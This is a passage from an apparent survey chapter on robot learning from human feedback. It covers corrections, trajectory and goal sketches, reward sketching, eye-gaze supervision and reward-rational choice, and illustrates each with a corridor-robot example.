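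The moment of the intervention gives another set, for which they tested two hypotheses. Under the monotonic hypothesis, the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they intervene, so each moment is better than the next. Under the peak-and-drop hypothesis, the behaviour looks steadily better up to some point and then gets worse. This seems the natural hypothesis for a robot that crosses the corridor well and then turns towards the wrong door. Nobody records where the peak was, so the learner has to guess it, fit the values, and revise the guess until the two agree.

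From each set of pairs, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network that gives every moment a value, much as a reward model does. They then tested whether those values could identify the goal that the person had in mind, and how well they predicted the time left before the person intervened. These are the results from the runs in which they chose their settings:

| Pairs built from | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the time left |
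|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path against planned path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop before the intervention | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The error for goals is a KL divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities are from a target centred on the true goal and is zero for a perfect match. People's actions after stepping in best predicted their goal, and the steady decline beforehand best predicted when they would step in. The simpler hypothesis about timing beat peak-and-drop on both tests. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one, so an intervention seems to give more information about whether things were getting worse than about how moments rank across the whole run.

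A combined model, with one value function for the moment of a correction and another for its content, did well on both tests. It clearly beat a version of MILE adapted to the same data, and it still performed well on people whose corrections it hadn't trained on. It was not significantly better than the best single source on either test, so its advantage is that one model can do both jobs.

The timing predictions are of limited use. Every run in the data ended in a correction, so the model learned to estimate how soon a person would intervene but not whether they would. It also received the true goal when making those predictions. The researchers kept only corrections from the first 90% of a path, but people supervising the poorly performing robot typically waited until about 95% when its motion was legible or predictable. The 876 corrections therefore probably leave out many late ones. Wang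 and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so nobody knows whether they would reduce the number of corrections it needs.

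## Trajectory sketches

Corrections come after the robot has started to go wrong. If the person sees the puddle beforehand, they could take a picture of the corridor, draw a line around the water to the left-hand door, and let the robot follow it. Unlike an ordinary demonstration, this doesn't require them to know how to drive the robot. But the policy has to learn what drawn lines mean, and drawing thousands of training examples would take a lot of work.

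### Sketches made after the fact

*RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) took its training sketches from existing demonstrations. A recording of a robot arm includes the position of its gripper at every moment. Given the camera's position, the system can calculate where each gripper position falls in the image and join the points into a line. This hindsight sketch is the line someone could have drawn to request the motion the robot made. The method produced sketches for about 73,000 demonstrations of kitchen tasks without anyone having to draw them.

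The amount of red in the line's colour shows how much of the task has passed and, in one version, the amount of green shows the gripper's height. A green circle marks where the gripper closes on an object, and a blue circle marks where it lets go.

The policy learns by behaviour cloning. At every step it receives the sketch and the six latest camera images, but no written instruction. To make a sketch, a person draws on the robot's first camera image with a mouse and clicks to add the circles. They can also enter heights for a few points, and the program fills in the heights between them.

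Gu and colleagues tested the policy on seven skills absent from the training data. They compared it with three other policies: RT-1, which learned from the same demonstrations but takes written instructions; RT-2, which also learned from a large collection of questions and answers about images; and a version of RT-1 that takes a picture of the finished task.

| Task | Flat sketch | Sketch with heights | RT-1 | RT-2 | Goal image |
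|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a container | 75% | 75% | 0% | 33% | 8% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 67% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Restock a drawer | 92% | 67% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Fold a towel | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swivel a chair | 0% | 70% | 17% | 0% | 50% |
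| Overall | 50% | 67% | 17% | 11% | 26% |

The instruction "fold the towel" is unlike any in the training data, but the arm moves much as it does when it picks something up and puts it down elsewhere. Drawing helps because a line, unlike a sentence, conveys that similarity to the policy.

These success rates are for carefully chosen sketches. For each scene, the researchers had a separately trained policy try different sketches and kept the first one that worked, or the last one if none did. A person's first sketch would probably do worse. This policy was the version with heights, which may also have favoured that version over flat sketches.

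The policy could depart from the line to adjust its grip to the object in front of it. When paths came from videos of a person's hand, the two versions of the policy picked up objects 94% and 100% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that moved the gripper exactly along the path. In another test, the policy failed to open a drawer by the handle and then tried the edge. This flexibility isn't always an advantage. When a language model had written code to produce precise, straight paths, the program that followed the path exactly was better at opening drawers (71% against 60%).

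### The missing dimension

A line on a photograph doesn't show depth, so a point on it could place a robot arm anywhere along the camera's line of sight. Given the same flat path, the version of the policy that also used heights lifted an object, while the version without them pushed it further away from the camera. The corridor robot avoids this problem because it stays on the floor, where each point in the picture matches one real place.

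Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025), in *L2D2*, measure how much a picture loses:

share lost = Var(z) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z))

Here z is the direction the camera faces, x and y are the directions across the picture, and Var is the variance of the robot's positions in each direction. If the variances are 4, 3 and 1, a camera facing along the first direction loses half of the variation, and one facing along the last loses only an eighth. Mehta and colleagues therefore point the camera along the direction in which the robot moves least.

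People can have trouble supplying the missing dimension. In a study with 12 people who were new to drawing for robots, participants found it unclear how to specify heights, and the robot failed to grasp blocks because the heights were wrong. With another interface, people drew the same path on pictures from two cameras, but their two drawings often didn't match. L2D2 did better than both, using four drawings and one physical demonstration per person for each task. The comparison was a little unfair to RT-Trajectory, though, because it used a simplified version trained on 160 demonstrations.

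A computer that supplies the path can also supply its depth. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *3D HAMSTER* that many current policies work in three dimensions, and that systems adapt a flat path by giving each point the depth of whatever surface lies behind it in the image. A path that lifts a cup in front of a wall would then run along the wall. Their planning model produces a three-dimensional path directly and outperformed flat guidance in simulation and on real robots.

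### Drawings as rough demonstrations

L2D2 uses drawings as training data. The system takes one photograph, digitally rearranges the objects in it, and prompts the person to draw the task again for each new layout. The person sets the gripper's rotation with sliders and opens and closes it with buttons. The system then converts the drawings into states and actions for behaviour cloning.

In a test with expert users, a robot learned to lift a block or push a bowl about as well from 50 drawings and 10 physical demonstrations as from 60 physical demonstrations. It did significantly worse with the drawings alone. People who draw a block going into a basket assume that the robot has grasped the block, so a robot trained only on drawings may miss the block and still continue to the basket. People who demonstrate with the real robot sometimes miss too, and their second attempts show the robot how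 to recover.

*Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses even rougher demonstrations. People draw a path on photographs taken from two angles, a neural network combines the two drawings into a three-dimensional path, and the robot follows it without reacting to what happens. The drawings don't include gripper movements. The system clones a first policy from these runs and then improves it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. At each step, the robot takes either the cloned policy's action or the new policy's action, whichever has the higher predicted return. It also gets a small bonus for moving as it did in the sketched runs.

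In simulation, this method reached about 96% of the performance of a similar one that started from high-quality demonstrations, and it did well even on tasks that required the gripper. On a real robot, the cloned policy picked up and placed toast successfully 36% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 80%. The policy pressed a button successfully 80% of the time both before and after reinforcement learning.

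However, the reward has to come from another source, and it can lead the robot away from what the person drew. If the corridor robot were rewarded only for reaching the doors, it could learn through practice to switch from the sketched route B back to the shorter, wet route A. Only the bonus for resembling the sketch would discourage this.

### Steering a trained policy

A drawing can also direct a policy that has already learned several ways to do a task. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to pass the puddle on either side. It could generate several paths and take the one closest to the person's line, measured by adding up the distances between matching points. Even if the person carelessly drew a line that clips the water, the robot would then choose a dry path on the correct side. The method fails if none of the robot's paths comes close to the line.

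*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) compared this with ways of steering a diffusion policy towards the sketch while it refines noise into a path. In a simulated maze, steering generally brought the paths closer to the sketch but also caused more collisions. A common steering method can produce a compromise that matches neither the sketch nor anything the policy learned to do. The paper's own method repeats the refinement several times at each noise level, which favours paths that are both close to the sketch and likely under the policy. It gave the best balance between following the sketch and avoiding walls.

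But the person may be steering precisely because the policy's usual behaviour is wrong. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, therefore use a separate small model to turn a drawn line, a target point or a rough direction into a draft of the robot's next movements. They trained it on 500 recordings of a robot moving about, with hindsight sketches as labels. The main policy then revises the draft. In the basic version, the system mixes the draft with random noise and lets the policy refine the result:

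starting point = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

At γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 the draft has no effect. The system raises γ as the robot moves, so the drawing has most influence at first and the policy's influence gradually grows. Using only random noise made this change too abrupt, because even a little refinement pulled the draft strongly towards the trajectories the policy usually produces. The full system starts from noise that the policy would turn back into something close to the draft, and adds random noise to it.

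Zou and colleagues trained three policies to put bread in a pot or in either slot of a toaster. The written instruction was the same for all three targets, so people used drawings to steer the robot to the intended one. With π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, average task progress rose from 59.6% without steering to between 72.4% and 89.8%, depending on the target. People steered two or three times per run. With FastWAM, the weakest of the three policies when steered, progress rose from 46.2% to between 52.3% and 62.3%.

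The robot moved in the indicated direction after at least 97% of the inputs, so most of the remaining failures probably came from details the inputs didn't specify, such as exactly how to grip the bread. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress as experienced users but had to steer more often.

Steered runs can also train the policy, much as takeovers do in DAgger. Even successful runs may include hesitation and repeated grasps, so Zou and colleagues keep only the ones that resemble expert demonstrations and don't take too long. After two or three rounds of training on three tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose by 15.5%, and the number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60.

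Other systems train the policy to use lines drawn on its camera image. In *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (2026), the policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and written instructions into movements. It learns from images with arrows drawn on them, which can curve, for example to take the gripper round the post of a rack. The arrows come from planned paths, not from a person. In *HAMSTER* (2025), a vision-language model draws the path from a camera image and a written instruction, and in *GT-VLA* (2026) another model predicts the rest of the path as the robot moves. In these systems, the person gives the goal in words and the computer draws the path.

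### Drawing the goal

People can draw how the scene should look at the end. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to work from such drawings, again making most of them after the demonstrations had been recorded. They drew 500 final camera images by hand, used these drawings to adapt a network that turns photographs into line drawings, and applied the network to the last image of each of about 80,000 demonstrations.

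On straightforward tasks, the sketch policy did about as well as policies that take instructions or photographs. When there were irrelevant objects on the table, people's ratings for position were 1.63 times as high for the sketch policy as for the photograph policy. A photograph includes every object in view, but someone drawing the scene can leave out the irrelevant ones.

In the corridor, a goal drawing would show the robot standing at the left door. It would specify which door to reach, but the robot could still walk through the puddle on the way.

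### Reward sketching

Reward sketching also involves drawing a line, but the line is a graph of the robot's progress, not a path for it to follow. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019), a person moves through a video of the robot and draws a curve showing how close it is to finishing the task at each moment, from 0 to 1. The curve gives a rating for every frame, so it is a form of scalar feedback.

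Annotators could produce hundreds of ratings a minute. They agreed on which moments in a video were better but often used different parts of the scale, so the reward model learns mainly from the order. Whenever the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model minimises

loss = max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

where r is the model's score. Suppose someone draws the curve at 0.2 when the corridor robot steps aside and at 0.6 once it has passed the puddle. If the model scores those frames 0.30 and 0.35, the loss is 0.05, and it disappears once the scores are 0.1 apart. A second loss teaches the model which frames count as success.

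Cabi and colleagues trained a reward model for lifting a green block using curves drawn for 894 recordings. They used it to score about 38,000 recordings, most of them made for other purposes, and trained a policy on all of them without further practice on the robot. The policy lifted familiar blocks in 80% of trials, whereas one trained only on recordings of lifting never succeeded. Early policies often exploited mistakes in the reward model. Annotators then drew curves for the recordings that showed the problem, and two or three rounds were usually enough. The method doesn't suit tasks where speed matters, or repeated movements such as walking, because people can't easily tell which of two moments is further along.

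### What the line leaves out

A line from the start of the corridor to the left door shows the robot's route, B, and the order in which it should cross the tiles. RT-Trajectory's colours show timing only as a share of the whole run, so a slow crossing and a fast one produce the same sketch if both are steady. The line also doesn't show force, which an arm needs to control when wiping a table. If someone leaves a bucket on route B after the line is drawn, the robot must decide for itself whether to wait or go round. Gu and colleagues note that people can't mark where the robot must follow the line strictly, which in the corridor matters mainly beside the puddle.

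A sketched line doesn't show why the person drew a bend in it. They may have wanted the robot to avoid water or to pass close to a window.

The sketch gets the robot through the correct door because the person who drew it had read the sign. In RT-Trajectory, the policy still receives the sketch when the robot reaches the doors, so the robot can go left without remembering the sign. If the sign points right the next day, the old sketch leads to the wrong door, and without a sketch the robot has to guess again.

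Many sketches could teach the rule, because people draw on the first camera image, which shows the sign. A model like the one in HAMSTER could learn to end its lines at the left door when the sign points left. But a single sketch doesn't show that the choice of door depended on the sign. The image also includes the puddle and everything else in the corridor, so the model would need enough varied examples to learn which of these mattered.

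## Eye gaze

An eye tracker can record that a person looked at a sign before driving a robot to the left-hand door. A sketch or an ordinary demonstration doesn't record this. Since a glance doesn't show what the robot should do, researchers nearly always record gaze together with a demonstration and use the gaze data to help the learner interpret the demonstrated actions.

### From eye movements to a map

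People see sharply only in a small area, about the width of a finger at arm's length. Their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade), so the fixations give a rough record of the details they took in. Eye trackers sit under a screen, in a headset or in a pair of glasses. Before recording, the person looks at a series of known points so that the software can match their eye positions to places in the picture.

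*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known collection of gaze data for learning agents. Four people played 20 Atari games for a total of 117 hours while a tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. The researchers calibrated the tracker with 16 points before each session and checked the same points afterwards. The average error was less than 1% of the screen.

Software then turns each gaze point into a blurred spot, which allows for tracking errors and for the size of the area people see sharply. The spots add up to a heat map of the image. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, also include gaze from nearby frames:

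map for frame i = Σ α^|j| × spot at the gaze point of frame i + j

The sum runs over frames before and after frame i. In the Atari experiments α is 0.7, so gaze from one frame away has a weight of 0.7 and gaze from three frames away 0.34. The spots also widen slightly with distance in time. A fixation leaves a strong mark because it lasts for many frames, while a saccade leaves hardly any. The map can include later frames because training uses recordings, and these frames help because the eyes' next move is often to something that is about to matter.

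The learner must also pair each action with the image the person was reacting to. People take about a quarter of a second to react, and an Atari game running at full speed shows 15 frames in that time. *Atari-HEAD* paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. A physical robot can't easily be paused like this. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead synchronised the clocks of the eye tracker and the robot, which removes delays between the machines but not the person's reaction time.

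The robot had three cameras, but the operator saw only one image at a time, so the system calculated where each gaze point would fall in the other two. This failed for a fifth to a third of attempted transfers to the wrist cameras, and in those cases the system used the centre of the image as the gaze point.

A neural network trained on enough gaze recordings can predict where people would look in a new picture. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *AGIL* that 15 minutes of gaze data per game was enough for good predictions. The correlation between predicted and recorded gaze maps fell from 0.48 to 0.39 when the network had trained on a different player, so people playing the same game look at somewhat different things.

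### Masks and dropout

The most direct way to use a gaze map is as a mask. AGIL multiplies the image by the predicted map, which darkens the areas people would be unlikely to look at. A player may also be relying on something they saw earlier, so the policy also receives the full image through a second set of network layers.

In the submarine game Seaquest, masking raised the accuracy of predicting the player's action from 46% to 62%. The picture alone doesn't show which of two identical-looking enemies the player is going for, but gaze does. On the *Atari-HEAD* recordings, the same method raised game scores by an average of 115% over plain behaviour cloning.

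Part of AGIL's advantage over plain cloning came from its larger network, not from gaze. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) gave the second set of layers another copy of the full image instead of the masked one, and this network also beat plain cloning.

Gaze can also control dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, switch off more units in the parts of the picture that drivers ignore:

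P(keep a unit) = 1 − d × (1 − g)

Here g is the value of the gaze map at that place, from 0 to 1, and d is the highest probability of dropping a unit. With d = 0.7, the network always keeps units where the driver looked most and keeps units in ignored areas 30% of the time.

Guiding dropout with a gaze map made little difference on simulated tracks that the network had trained on. On new tracks, the network's steering error was 23.5% lower than with ordinary dropout. The average distance between driving errors rose from 0.40 to 0.61 km in traffic and from 0.48 to 0.79 km on an empty road. A fixed spot in the middle of the picture, where drivers look most of the time, helped less than the gaze map. The network probably improved because it ignored scenery, which changes from track to track.

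### A loss for ignoring what people looked at

AGIL and gaze-controlled dropout both need a gaze map whenever the policy runs, so a second network has to keep predicting one. Saran and colleagues use gaze only during training. Their policy network produces a grid of activity over the image, which they rescale to add up to 1. If f is the network's share of activity in a region and g is the person's share of gaze there, then

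gaze loss = Σ g × log(g / f)

total loss = (1 − w) × (−log π(a | s)) + w × gaze loss

The first part of the total is the usual cloning loss, and w sets the weight of the gaze loss.

Suppose a person steers along route B with a mop bucket beside the puddle. Their gaze map puts 0.8 on the puddle and 0.2 on the dry tile they are heading for. Three networks all give the person's action a probability of 0.9, so they have the same cloning loss, but their activity is in different places. With w = 0.1, the losses are:

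| Network | Puddle | Dry tile | Bucket | Gaze loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the bucket | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.66 | 0.26 |
| Divides its activity | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Matches the person | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Gaze can reduce causal confusion, the problem of copying the wrong cue, because the gaze loss is lower for a network that swerves around puddles than for one that swerves around buckets.

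Saran and colleagues did not want to penalise activity in places where nobody looked, since people can use things without looking at them. The loss still penalises it indirectly. Those regions add nothing to the sum themselves, but the activity has to add up to 1, so activity on the bucket leaves less for the puddle and raises the loss. A small w limits this effect.

To test for causal confusion, the researchers printed the player's previous action on each image. The marker lowered scores by 47.8% on average with plain cloning and by 34.0% with the gaze loss. This was a fairly easy test, because they added the marker to existing recordings, so the players couldn't have looked at it. In real driving, a driver may well glance at a misleading cue such as a dashboard light.

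### Do the Atari gains hold up?

Saran and colleagues report that the gaze loss raised scores by an average of 95% over plain cloning, using 15 minutes of demonstrations per game. Banayeeanzade and colleagues later compared several methods on their own recordings of 15 games, training eight policies for each method and game. Their method uses a different gaze loss, the squared difference between the gaze map and the network's activity. They also tested OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training and uses no gaze.

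| Method | Average gain over cloning, ordinary games | Average gain, previous action shown |
|---|---|---|
| Saran and colleagues' gaze loss | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL's mask | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Gaze-controlled dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze loss | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO, without gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze-controlled dropout with Banayeeanzade and colleagues' loss | 22.7% | 32.7% |

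The large early gains almost disappeared. Average percentage gains can depend heavily on games where plain cloning scores almost nothing. In the original AGIL experiments, for example, the score in Breakout rose from 1.6 to 19.9, a gain of over 1,100%, though the best human score was 508. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded new demonstrations because plain cloning had done poorly on the *Atari-HEAD* data, so the earlier methods may have looked good partly because they started from a weak policy.

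OREO did as well as the best single gaze method on the ordinary games. Gaze helped more when the images contained a misleading marker, and it also helped when combined with other methods. In a driving simulator, Banayeeanzade and colleagues' loss improved the driving score by about 8% on both familiar and new routes. The tasks were chosen because they often produce causal confusion.

### Gaze in robot training

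Pani and colleagues recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by 20 people, who controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera pictures on a screen. They used the gaze maps to train vision-language-action models, whose attention weights set how much each image patch contributes when the model processes the instruction. During training, an added loss of the same form as Saran and colleagues' shifts these weights towards the places where the operator looked, so the trained policy needs no gaze data to run.

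Across 18 real tasks, with 100 attempts at each, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The largest gain was in putting a cup on a plate, from 39% to 64%. On six of the tasks, the researchers also replaced the recorded gaze with other maps:

| Map used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| An existing model's guess at where people would look | 67.2% |
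| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 49.5% |

Recorded gaze gave the best results on every task, but the existing model provided more than half of the improvement without an eye tracker. The weight of the loss mattered as much as the map. Increasing the weight tenfold lowered average success to 58.0%, slightly below training without gaze, and a very large weight lowered it to 38.0%.

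The equipment used for a demonstration can change where people look. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025), Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues asked people to move cutlery by hand and with various robot controls. When people worked by hand, they mostly looked at the object or the place where it should go. When they controlled a separate robot arm, they looked more at its gripper, probably because they couldn't feel where it was.

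Ishida and colleagues then trained policies on one set of robot demonstrations. They used gaze from the different set-ups to choose which part of each image to keep, and blended the rest with a distracting pattern. With unfamiliar objects on the table, the robot picked up a fork in 19% of trials without gaze, 69% with gaze from people working by hand, and none with gaze from people controlling the robot arm. There were only 16 trials per condition, but the differences are large.

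Pani and colleagues' operators also controlled a separate robot, and their gaze helped. This may be because the method only adjusts the attention weights and leaves the whole image visible, so a glance at the gripper matters less. Another possible reason is that the operators watched the robot through its own cameras. Ishida and colleagues found that asking people to look at the relevant objects moved their gaze back towards those objects, but people wearing headsets found the task more demanding when given this instruction.

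Researchers have found several other uses for gaze:

- Takizawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation*, split demonstrations into subtasks at the moments when the operator's gaze moves to a new object.
- *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) describes a robot that processes the area around a gaze point in more detail than the rest of the picture. This greatly reduces the computation and makes the robot less sensitive to distracting backgrounds.
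- In *Gaze2Act* (2026), the policy also receives gaze while it is running, so a person can guide the robot by looking at things.

### What recording requires

Gaze data can be collected only while someone does the task or watches it. In a simulated test, Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of people who only watched demonstrations, and using it raised a policy's success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. Blinks, glances away from the screen and tracker errors made about 5% of the frames in the AGIL recordings unusable. The data are noisier outside a laboratory, where people move around and the scene has no fixed edges. Not every demonstration needs gaze data, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues' method still worked reasonably well in two Atari games with gaze for only a fifth of the data.

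Recording gaze also raises privacy problems. Eye-tracking glasses film whatever is in front of the wearer, including other people, and a record of where someone looked can reveal interests they didn't mean to share. If a policy uses gaze only in training, at least its eventual owner doesn't need to be tracked.

### Looking, using and remembering

Gaze data shows where someone looked, but not what they learned by looking. A person reading the corridor sign produces the same gaze map whether it points left or right. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy would ignore misleading cues if those cues didn't affect people's gaze and if the gaze map captured everything the policy's image layers had extracted. They accept that neither condition fully holds in practice. A policy that met the second condition couldn't tell a left-pointing sign from a right-pointing one. A robot that looked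 in the right places but never moved would also satisfy the gaze loss, so training needs the demonstrated actions as well.

People also look at things that turn out not to matter. In one *Atari-HEAD* example, a player guiding a chicken across a road was watching a red car a fifth of a second before a pink one hit the chicken, so a gaze map of that moment marks the wrong car. Conversely, people can notice something at the edge of their vision, or keep it in mind, without looking at it. Saran and colleagues therefore treat gaze as evidence that a region matters, but don't treat a lack of gaze as evidence that the region is unimportant.

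In the corridor, the gaze map from the start marks the sign, so a gaze loss would increase the network's activity there. That could help a robot with a memory identify the sign as worth storing. But the person also looked at the puddle, and the recording doesn't show which of these glances affected the choice of door.

A person facing two doors might look at the left one because they are heading for it. The current picture doesn't show which door they have chosen, so a network that predicts gaze from that picture would have to split its prediction between the two. The person's live gaze would reveal their choice, but using it would mean that the person was steering the robot.

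Including earlier gaze in the map doesn't solve the problem. With α = 0.7, a glance from ten frames ago has a weight of only 3%, and in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' recordings ten frames lasted a second at most. The old gaze point is also placed on the current picture, so if the robot has moved, the point marks whatever is now in that position. *Gaze-VLM* (2025), which trains models to predict what a person will do next, suggests that its use of gaze may not capture human working memory over longer periods. The recording shows that the person read the sign at the start, but the robot would need other evidence, such as an annotation linking the two moments, to learn that they recalled it at the doors.

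## How far each kind of feedback narrows down the reward

So far, each kind of feedback has come with its own model of the person giving it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found that one formula covers most of these models, so researchers can compare how much a learner can work out about the same unknown reward from each kind.

### One formula for many signals

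Jeon and colleagues treat a signal as a reward-rational choice, meaning a choice that favours options with a higher return. The learner needs to know the set of options, which is everything the person could have done instead. It also needs to know which trajectory of the robot each option stands for, since a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or the press of a button. Then

P(option) = exp(β × R(its trajectory)) / Σ exp(β × R(trajectory of each option))

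This formula is the Bradley–Terry model when the options are two clips, and the Boltzmann model of demonstrations when they are all possible trajectories. If the learner knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best return on average, this formula adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

| Signal | What the person could have chosen | Trajectory each option stands for |
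|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory they could have performed | That trajectory |
| Push | Any push | The robot's planned path, bent by that push |
| Stop | Stopping the robot or leaving it alone | Standing still from then on, or finishing the planned path |
| Plus or minus | Either key | For plus, what the robot did; for minus, what the person expected it to do |

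The formula also applies to some traces people leave unintentionally. For example, if a carpet lies on the shortest path and nobody has walked on it, people have probably been choosing to go around it.

The learner often has to guess which options the person had, and it can guess wrong. Suppose a cleaning trolley blocks route B and the robot doesn't know. When the person takes A, the robot infers that they rejected B and so don't much mind water. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot's list of options was so wrong that the person's choice looked like the worst option under the true reward. The robot then shifted its beliefs strongly towards the opposite reward.

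Gaze has no row in the table because a glance at the puddle doesn't stand for any trajectory. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't fit all feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues note that some kinds only help a learner interpret other feedback. Gaze can help in this way when demonstrations fit several rewards equally well. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019), the learner also considered how long people looked at a bowl and a plate, which improved the learned policy even with a single ambiguous demonstration.

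### Two unknown penalties

Suppose the corridor robot doesn't know the penalty for a step, s, or the penalty for a wet tile, w. Route A has a return of −4s − w, B has −6s and C has −10s. If the person never makes a mistake, the route they choose must have a return at least as high as that of each alternative, so each choice gives an inequality.

A demonstration of B implies that B is at least as good as C, so s ≥ 0, and at least as good as A, so w ≥ 2s.

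If the person compares A with C, neither of which is the best route, and prefers A, then −4s − w ≥ −10s, so w ≤ 6s. A demonstration of the best route can't give this upper limit, because it doesn't rank the other routes.

On a graph of s against w, each inequality rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin. The remaining penalties form a wedge called the feasible reward region. Its size is easy to calculate as a share of all directions from the origin. These include directions with negative penalties, which would mean the person enjoys long walks or wet floors.

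| Feedback | What remains possible | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to C | s ≥ 0 | 50% |
| B preferred to A | w ≥ 2s | 50% |
| Demonstration of B | s ≥ 0 and w ≥ 2s | 7.4% |
| B preferred to A, and A to C | 2s ≤ w ≤ 6s | 4.8% |

One demonstration narrows the region more than any single comparison does, but two well-chosen comparisons narrow it more than any number of flawless demonstrations of B. Ratings that put B, A and C in three separate categories, in that order, would leave the same region as the two comparisons. If the robot sets off on A and the person corrects it to B, this gives w ≥ 2s.

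Stops are harder to fit into the formula, which treats a stopped robot as standing still for the rest of the run. If standing still has zero reward and reaching the doors is worth g, stopping the robot as it sets off on route A implies that 0 ≥ g − 4s − w. This introduces a third unknown, g, and doesn't compare A with any other route. The inequality is also false for someone who would accept a wet crossing if it were the only way, but stops the robot to send it along B instead.

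### Few queries and unlimited queries

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, made the same kind of comparison on small grids with two kinds of tile. Their feasible region contains every list of reward weights θ that satisfies

θ · (Φ(better trajectory) − Φ(worse trajectory)) ≥ 0

for every pair the feedback ranks, where Φ again stands for the feature totals. They limit the length of θ to 1 and use the region's volume as the measure of reward ambiguity.

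With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A demonstration compares the best action with all the alternatives at every tile it visits, whereas each of the other signals gives a single inequality. A stop is especially limited because its inequality involves only features the robot meets on that one trajectory.

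Larian and colleagues then varied the number of queries from 1 to 20. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge of possible rewards. Comparisons narrowed the reward almost as much as demonstrations at about 15 queries, but corrections and stops levelled off with much of the ambiguity remaining.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region of possible rewards. This follows because the paper treats every other signal as a comparison between particular trajectories, so a complete set of comparisons includes all the others. The region is strictly smaller than another signal's as long as at least one comparison adds information the other signal lacks, as A against C does in the corridor. Corrections lack only comparisons between trajectories that start in different places. All the corridor's routes start on the same tile, so unlimited corrections there, including ones from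 C to A, would narrow the region as far as comparisons do.

Comparisons may gain this advantage only after a lot of feedback. According to the paper's discussion, comparisons overtake demonstrations as the number of queries grows, but in its measured volumes demonstrations are ahead at every number of queries up to 20. Counting queries also treats a full demonstration of the task as equal to one choice between two clips.

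The results depend on three strong assumptions: the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner already knows those features, and the teacher never makes a mistake. If someone who has demonstrated B later chooses C over B by accident, even once, the two signals together imply that s = 0, so the robot concludes that long walks carry no penalty. More correct answers can't undo this, because the learner never discards an inequality.

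Baur and colleagues tested ratings, which Larian and colleagues did not. In a simulated grid of 100 tiles, they compared the rewards learned from 2 demonstrations, 256 comparisons and 128 ratings. The demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated routes but left large areas undetermined. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could produce estimates that were too high for tiles the agent often passed through. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the tiles around it.

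### Why one environment may not be enough

Suppose the puddle stretches from wall to wall, so that every route crosses exactly one wet tile. The penalty w then lowers every return by the same amount and cancels out of every comparison. Even if the person ranked every possible route, the robot couldn't infer whether w is 3, 30 or 0.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the differences between trajectories in one environment don't cover all the features that distinguish trajectories in another, some wrong reward will fit all the feedback anyone could give in the first environment but contradict feedback from the second. They also computed the feasible regions for 200 random layouts of a six-tile grid, using every optimal demonstration in each. Some layouts left only a thin wedge, while others left a much larger region.

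A demonstration in a different place can therefore help more than a repeat. If the same person walks through a puddle elsewhere to save four steps, then w ≤ 4s. Combined with the demonstration of B, this puts w between 2s and 4s. All the comparisons in the original corridor together could not give a range that narrow.

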